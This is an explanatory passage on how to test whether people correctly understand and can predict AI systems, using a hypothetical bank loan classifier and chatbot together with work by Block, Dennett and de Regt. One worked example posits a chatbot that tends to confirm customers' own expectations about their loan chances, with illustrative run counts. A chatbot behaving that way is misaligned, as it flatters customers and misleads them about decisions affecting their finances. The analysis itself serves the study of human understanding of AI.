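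Reliance is harder to measure when a system writes free text. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) used questions with definite answers, which made it possible to count how often a participant's final answer was correct and how often it matched the AI's. With a letter or an essay, people may keep one paragraph and rewrite the next. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests measuring how much of the output people adopt, for example by counting the words or suggestions they keep.

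### The case for keeping prediction tests

Predicting outputs is useful in itself when people can't see the output. Anna may have to tell a customer whether it is worth applying, or plan her week around the cases she expects the classifier to refuse. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues give the example of field workers who have to apply a decision rule themselves.

Knowing the decision boundary can also help someone find the error boundary. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw from their own formula that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, so they designed the apartment with three bathrooms. Their participants had the same weights but were busy estimating prices.

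It also helps people use information the system lacks. The 2021 version of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* calls this the "broken leg problem". A formula may predict very well whether someone will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. If Anna knows that an applicant's employer is about to close, she should overrule an approval only if the classifier hasn't already taken this into account. A tester can find out whether she knows how the classifier treats the employer by changing the employer on the form and asking her to predict the effect.

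There is some evidence that understanding an AI improves decisions made with it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes an experiment in which people fought simulated battles alongside an AI in which researchers had planted flaws. One version stopped attacking whenever there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of Marines. People with better mental models of the AI made better choices about when to use it, and could lure enemies out of that corner so that it kept working. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* reports that players who won more often had better estimates of their AI partner's abilities, though skilled players may simply be better at both winning and estimating.

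Decision tests are also expensive, as Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge, and a poor result can have several causes. If Anna approves too many bad loans, she may have misunderstood the classifier, or understood it but known too little about lending to spot its mistakes, or not looked at the explanations. A prediction test can help tell these causes apart. Anna should make her decisions before her predictions, so that predicting doesn't draw her attention to the classifier or give her a number to anchor on. With enough loan officers, the tester could check whether those who predict the classifier best also catch more of its errors.

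## Whether correct prediction shows correct understanding

Hase and Bansal value simulatability because it "indicates that a person understands why a model produces the outputs it does". The title of *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* makes a different claim, that people who can't predict a system don't understand it. Either claim could be true without the other, because someone might predict a system well without understanding it, or understand it and still predict it badly. Colin and colleagues also rely on the first claim, because they treat better predictions as evidence that heatmaps helped people understand the classifier.

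### Right predictions without understanding

Suppose the bank's classifier takes incomes and debts only in whole thousands, from 1,000 to 100,000, so that there are 10,000 possible applications. A person who had memorised the decision on every one would score 100 per cent in forward simulation. They would do just as well in counterfactual simulation, because an edited application is another one they have memorised. Yet they might never have noticed that the classifier refuses people whose debts exceed a third of their income.

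Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, used a much larger table to argue that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence. He was criticising the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Block imagined programmers recording every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's remarks are all sensible. The number of such conversations is enormous but finite. After each message from the judge, the machine finds a recorded conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next sentence. It would pass the test, but Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

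People can also perform well without understanding what they are doing. Block points out that someone could memorise replies in Chinese without understanding the language, or play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by repeating each one's moves against the other.

Block's argument is about whether a system is intelligent, but it also applies to prediction tests of whether a person understands a system. Someone who has memorised a table is repeating the observations of whoever compiled it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's argument, holding that the machine's linguistic behaviour matters rather than its internal processes.

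Complete tables are mostly a theoretical problem for a tester. If customers had only 1,000 possible opening messages and 1,000 possible follow-ups, a table of the chatbot's first two replies would already need about a million entries. Anyone who has memorised only part of such a table will have to guess when the tester uses an input outside that part.

Testing people on new inputs doesn't expose every kind of shallow knowledge. A barometer's reading falls because the air pressure falls, which often happens before a storm. Someone who knows only that low readings precede storms can make good forecasts on days they have never seen. But if the barometer is put in a sealed case and some of the air is pumped out, the reading will fall and the forecaster will wrongly predict a storm.

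Customers with heavy debts might be more likely to apologise when they write to a bank's chatbot. Someone who has noticed only that the chatbot often turns down people who apologise will predict its replies to new customers fairly well. If the chatbot responds to the debts, this person will wrongly predict a refusal when the tester adds an apology to a message from a man who owes very little.

Even editing an input does not always expose a mistaken rule. Anna believes that the classifier approves anyone who earns more than 40,000. If the tester cuts the eleventh applicant's income from 52,000 to 20,000, Anna correctly predicts that the classifier will refuse him. But it refuses him because his debts of 9,000 are now more than a third of his income.

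### Understanding without right predictions

Clara, an engineer, trained the language model behind the bank's chatbot. She knows what text she trained it on, and that it builds each reply piece by piece by calculating how likely each possible next piece is. But if the tester asks her whether the chatbot will encourage a man who owes 30,000 to apply for a loan, she has no idea. She is a little like a meteorologist who understands the atmosphere but can't say whether it will rain three weeks from now.

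Dennett (1971) noted in *Intentional Systems* that the best chess computers had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design. He distinguished three ways of predicting a system, which he called stances. From the physical stance, a person works out what will happen from the system's physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, they assume that each part will do what it is meant to do. From the intentional stance, they treat the system as having information and goals, and ask what the most reasonable action for it would be.

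Dennett thought that a player's best hope of beating a chess computer was to take the intentional stance and look for the computer's best move. A good player who knows nothing about computers may therefore predict its moves better than a programmer who plays badly.

Clara still understands how the chatbot produces text. She can predict that its replies will vary between runs at most settings, and that they will leave out any fee the bank introduced after the training unless someone adds it to the prompt. She doesn't understand what the chatbot has learned to do with loan enquiries, which is all that a test made up of loan enquiries measures.

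Clara could also get a perfect score on the loan classifier by running a copy of it on every application, and so could anyone else with a copy, even someone who has never thought about how it works. A perfect score obtained this way is not evidence of understanding, and one philosophical account of understanding explicitly excludes such cases.

### What counts as a correct mental model of a chatbot

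That account comes from de Regt and Dieks's *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003; published in 2005). They hold that scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as a crowd of moving particles can see, without working out by how much, that squeezing it into a smaller space will raise the pressure, because the particles will hit the walls more often.

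The criterion depends on the person as well as the theory. *Technological Understanding* (2025) describes it as skilled recognition of a theory's consequences, and notes that standards of intelligibility can differ between scientific communities. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) adopts the criterion because it lets researchers test whether scientists have understood something from results rather than methods. A tester could apply it to the chatbot by asking a person to predict which way its replies will shift if a customer's debts double, instead of the exact reply.

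De Regt and Dieks's account doesn't require the theory to be true. In *Scientific understanding* (2015), de Regt argues that intelligibility matters more than truth, so people can understand things through idealised or even fictional models. But an intelligible theory must also be consistent and fit the evidence, according to *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (2026).

Dennett's later paper *Real Patterns* (1991) offers a different standard. He argues that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list. His example is a picture made of 900 black and white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but if the picture is mostly regular black bars, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer. In the same way, the rule "refuse if debts exceed a third of income" replaces a table of 10,000 decisions. This criterion suggests that the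 person with the memorised table is missing the shorter description, though Dennett was not defining understanding.

Others hold that understanding requires a mental model that matches the mechanism. *Understanding Physics* (2021) sets out the view that genuine understanding depends on an explanation that is at least approximately correct, because scientists have often felt that they understood something when they were wrong. A milder version requires a person to grasp only what depends on what. *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping* (Linnemann and Michels, 2026) argues that one such proposal doesn't fit scientific practice well enough.

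Suppose Ben thinks the bank's chatbot tries to please customers. The table shows the verdict each view seems to imply.

| View | A correct mental model of a chatbot | Is Ben's correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction is the mark of understanding | Any account that correctly predicts replies to new and edited messages | Yes, if his predictions are right |
| Dennett | A description that predicts reliably and is shorter than a list of replies | Yes, even if no part of the chatbot corresponds to a wish to please |
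| de Regt and Dieks | A theory that fits the evidence and whose typical consequences the person can see without exact calculation | Yes, if he can see how replies will shift from case to case |
| The mental model must match the mechanism | An account of what produces the replies inside the chatbot | Only if something inside it plays this role |

The mechanism view differs from Dennett's when different mechanisms produce the same pattern. Dennett drew one set of pictures by printing clean bars and adding random noise, and another by scattering dots around five positions and then sharpening the contrast. Both sets show similar bars. He argues that someone with good evidence of how each set was made can still rationally describe both simply as bars. On the mechanism view, a person who thinks all the pictures began as clean bars has misunderstood the second set, however well they predict the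 next dot.

Knowing the mechanism is useful because the bank may retrain the chatbot or use it for a new purpose, and a person who knows what produces its replies has a better chance of foreseeing what will change. But if a correct mental model had to match the mechanism in detail, nobody, including Clara, would have one of a large language model. The milder requirement, that a person know which parts of a message the reply depends on, seems more useful for testing people because a tester can check it by editing messages.

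*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* takes a position between these views. It says that, other things being equal, the range and precision of a person's predictions roughly measure their understanding. But it treats prediction as only one criterion, because people may predict an object's behavior without being able to explain it, and science requires both.

### How much evidence a correct answer provides

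Suppose the tester wants to know whether Anna has a correct mental model of a chatbot or only a shallow heuristic. The correct mental model predicts 90 per cent of ordinary items and the heuristic 85 per cent. Anna gets 20 in a row right. To see how strongly this favours the correct mental model, the tester divides the probability of the result under one hypothesis by its probability under the other:

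likelihood ratio = 0.90²⁰ ÷ 0.85²⁰ = 0.122 ÷ 0.039 ≈ 3.1

A perfect run of 20 answers therefore favours the correct mental model by only about 3 to 1. Suppose the tester instead finds items on which the heuristic predicts 50 per cent of outputs correctly, while the correct mental model still predicts 90 per cent. Five correct answers then give a ratio of 0.90⁵ ÷ 0.50⁵, or about 19 to 1. The table also covers cases where Anna makes mistakes.

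| Result | Probability with correct mental model | Probability with heuristic | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 ordinary items | 0.122 | 0.039 | 3.1 |
| 18 of 20 ordinary items | 0.285 | 0.229 | 1.2 |
| 5 of 5 separating items | 0.590 | 0.031 | 18.9 |
| 4 of 5 separating items | 0.328 | 0.156 | 2.1 |

Someone with the correct mental model would score 18 out of 20 on average, but that score barely favours the hypothesis that a person has the correct model. If Anna does have it, the tester would need roughly 270 ordinary items to get evidence as strong as 19 to 1, but only about eight items that separate the hypotheses.

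The tester's conclusion should also depend on how common correct mental models are. If one user in ten has a correct model, 20 correct answers on ordinary items raise the chance that Anna has one from 10 to 26 per cent. Five correct answers on separating items raise it to 68 per cent.

These figures hold only if each item is an independent trial. If the five separating items are variations on one message, a single lucky guess could make all five of Anna's answers correct. The correct mental model may also do worse on unusual items than on ordinary ones. If it predicts only 70 per cent of them correctly, five correct answers favour it by about 5 to 1 instead of 19 to 1. The comparison also covers only two hypotheses, so it cannot rule out a third mental model that makes the same predictions as the correct one.

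### Two beliefs about the bank's chatbot

To find inputs that distinguish rival mental models, a tester can write down what each model predicts for a large pool of inputs and keep those on which the predictions differ. Halasz and Moran's novel calculator problems served much the same purpose.

Suppose Anna thinks the bank's chatbot applies the bank's policy, so she expects it to encourage customers with small debts and turn down those with large ones. Ben thinks it tries to please customers, so he expects it to confirm whatever they seem to believe about their chances. The tester writes four messages from a man who earns 52,000 and runs the chatbot 30 times on each.

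| Debts | What he writes | Anna's prediction | Ben's prediction | Chatbot encourages him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | "I should qualify easily" | Encourages | Encourages | 29 of 30 runs |
| 30,000 | "I probably owe too much" | Turns down | Turns down | 2 of 30 |
| 30,000 | "I should qualify easily" | Turns down | Encourages | 24 of 30 |
| 9,000 | "I probably owe too much" | Encourages | Turns down | 9 of 30 |

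Most real customers probably have a fair idea of their chances, so their messages resemble the first two. If 95 out of 100 messages do, and the two kinds in each pair are equally common, Anna can expect to predict 91.5 per cent of single replies correctly and Ben 94 per cent. On the last two messages alone, Anna can expect 25 per cent and Ben 75 per cent.

The tester needs both separating messages. With only the first, the results would also fit a third belief, that the chatbot turns people down only if they both owe a lot and sound pessimistic. If that were true, the chatbot would encourage the pessimistic man who owes 9,000, but it does so in only 9 of 30 runs.

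Ben isn't entirely right either. The chatbot encourages the man somewhat less often when he owes more, whichever remark he makes. A person who knew this would make the same four predictions as Ben. The tester could tell that person from Ben only by asking how often the chatbot will encourage the man, since Ben would give the same rate for both levels of debt.

We can't always decide between two mental models by using items on which their predictions differ. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett describes two people, Jones and Brown, who both make money betting on the same series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts that it will often fail. Brown has found some order in what Jones dismisses as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but has to work harder for each prediction. Dennett thinks both patterns are real.

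Dennett then imagines Jones and Brown interpreting one person's behaviour and sometimes disagreeing about what she will do next. Each is right in some of these cases, with no pattern that either could use to predict better. Dennett holds that there may then be no deeper fact about whose interpretation is correct. Anna and Ben's disagreement differs because Ben predicts better on both kinds of separating message.

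### Further checks

Unfamiliar inputs can show how far a person's knowledge extends. If Anna and Ben have only seen the chatbot handle personal loans, the tester could ask them about a customer who wants a mortgage. Memorised replies wouldn't help them. Block makes a similar point about his machine. It couldn't discuss recent events unless the programmers kept updating it, although they could make it imitate someone who has been cut off from the world for 25 years. A poor result on mortgages is harder to interpret, because the chatbot may follow a different pattern for them that Ben has had no chance to observe.

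The tester can also ask for reasons. If Ben says, "It will encourage him because he sounds sure of himself," the tester can check that rule against his other predictions. If the rule implies most of them, he is probably using it; otherwise, he may have invented it after choosing his answer. A person who gives no useful reason may still have learned the pattern, like the participants in Baer and colleagues' experiment who predicted the curves well but couldn't name the feature that decided them. Whether such a person understands the system depends partly on the definition of understanding. For example, Stuart argues in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (2025) that practical understanding requires skills, not merely abilities.

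Confidence ratings are most useful when people give one for every item. Suppose Anna and Ben each get nine of ten ordinary items right and five of ten unusual ones. Anna says she is 90 per cent sure of each ordinary answer and 50 per cent sure of each unusual one, while Ben says 90 per cent throughout. Their average squared error is 0.09 on the ordinary items, but on the unusual ones it is 0.25 for Anna and 0.41 for Ben. Though they are equally accurate, only Anna knows where her mental model is less reliable. A general rating of confidence wouldn't show this difference, and it can rise when accuracy doesn't, as it did among Hong and Roth's volunteers.

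A delayed retest helps to distinguish memorised replies from a rule. After a month, Anna has probably forgotten many individual replies, but she can still apply a simple rule if she has found one. The retest should include both old and new items, so that the tester can see whether her accuracy falls only on the items she studied. The delay does not help with someone who has an exceptional memory, such as the mnemonist Block imagines, who holds a brilliant philosophical conversation from a memorised script.

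### What a wrong prediction shows

Suppose Anna has now learned the classifier's real rule. An applicant earns 52,000 and owes 17,500. Anna estimates a third of 52,000 as about 18,000 and predicts "approve", but the exact limit is 17,333, so the classifier refuses him. Her prediction is wrong because her estimate was too high, even though her mental model is right.

Besides having a mental model, a person making a prediction has to read the input correctly, make assumptions about the situation and work out what follows. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett notes that a chess player may be right about what the computer is trying to do but not good enough at chess to find its best move. People can also have the knowledge they need but not use it, as happened with Kieras and Bovair's participants when the phaser bank was broken. For similar reasons, Block says that neither result of a Turing test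 is conclusive, since a machine may pass by accident or fail for some reason unrelated to its intelligence.

Because a chatbot's replies vary, even the best prediction will sometimes be wrong. If Ben predicts that the chatbot will encourage the confident man who owes 30,000, his prediction will be wrong in about one in five runs.

Dennett observes that when we wrongly predict what someone will do, we usually question our other assumptions before we conclude that they are irrational. We suppose, for example, that they didn't hear or don't speak English. This is reasonable for a single failure, but by doing it every time we can hold a false belief indefinitely. In *Real Patterns*, he gives the example of someone who insists that a woman didn't believe a gun was loaded because she thought the bullets were foil-wrapped chocolates. If we need a new excuse like this for every failed prediction,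 our account is probably wrong.

The pattern of mistakes can show whether Anna misapplied a good mental model or has a bad one. Arithmetic slips should occur mostly near the limit and include both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. If she still went by income, she would wrongly predict approval for high earners with heavy debts, including those far above the limit. The tester can also repeat the case with easier numbers, such as an income of 60,000 and debts of 21,000. If Anna now predicts a refusal, she probably got the division wrong the first time. If she predicts approval again, the tester has more reason to doubt that she knows the rule.
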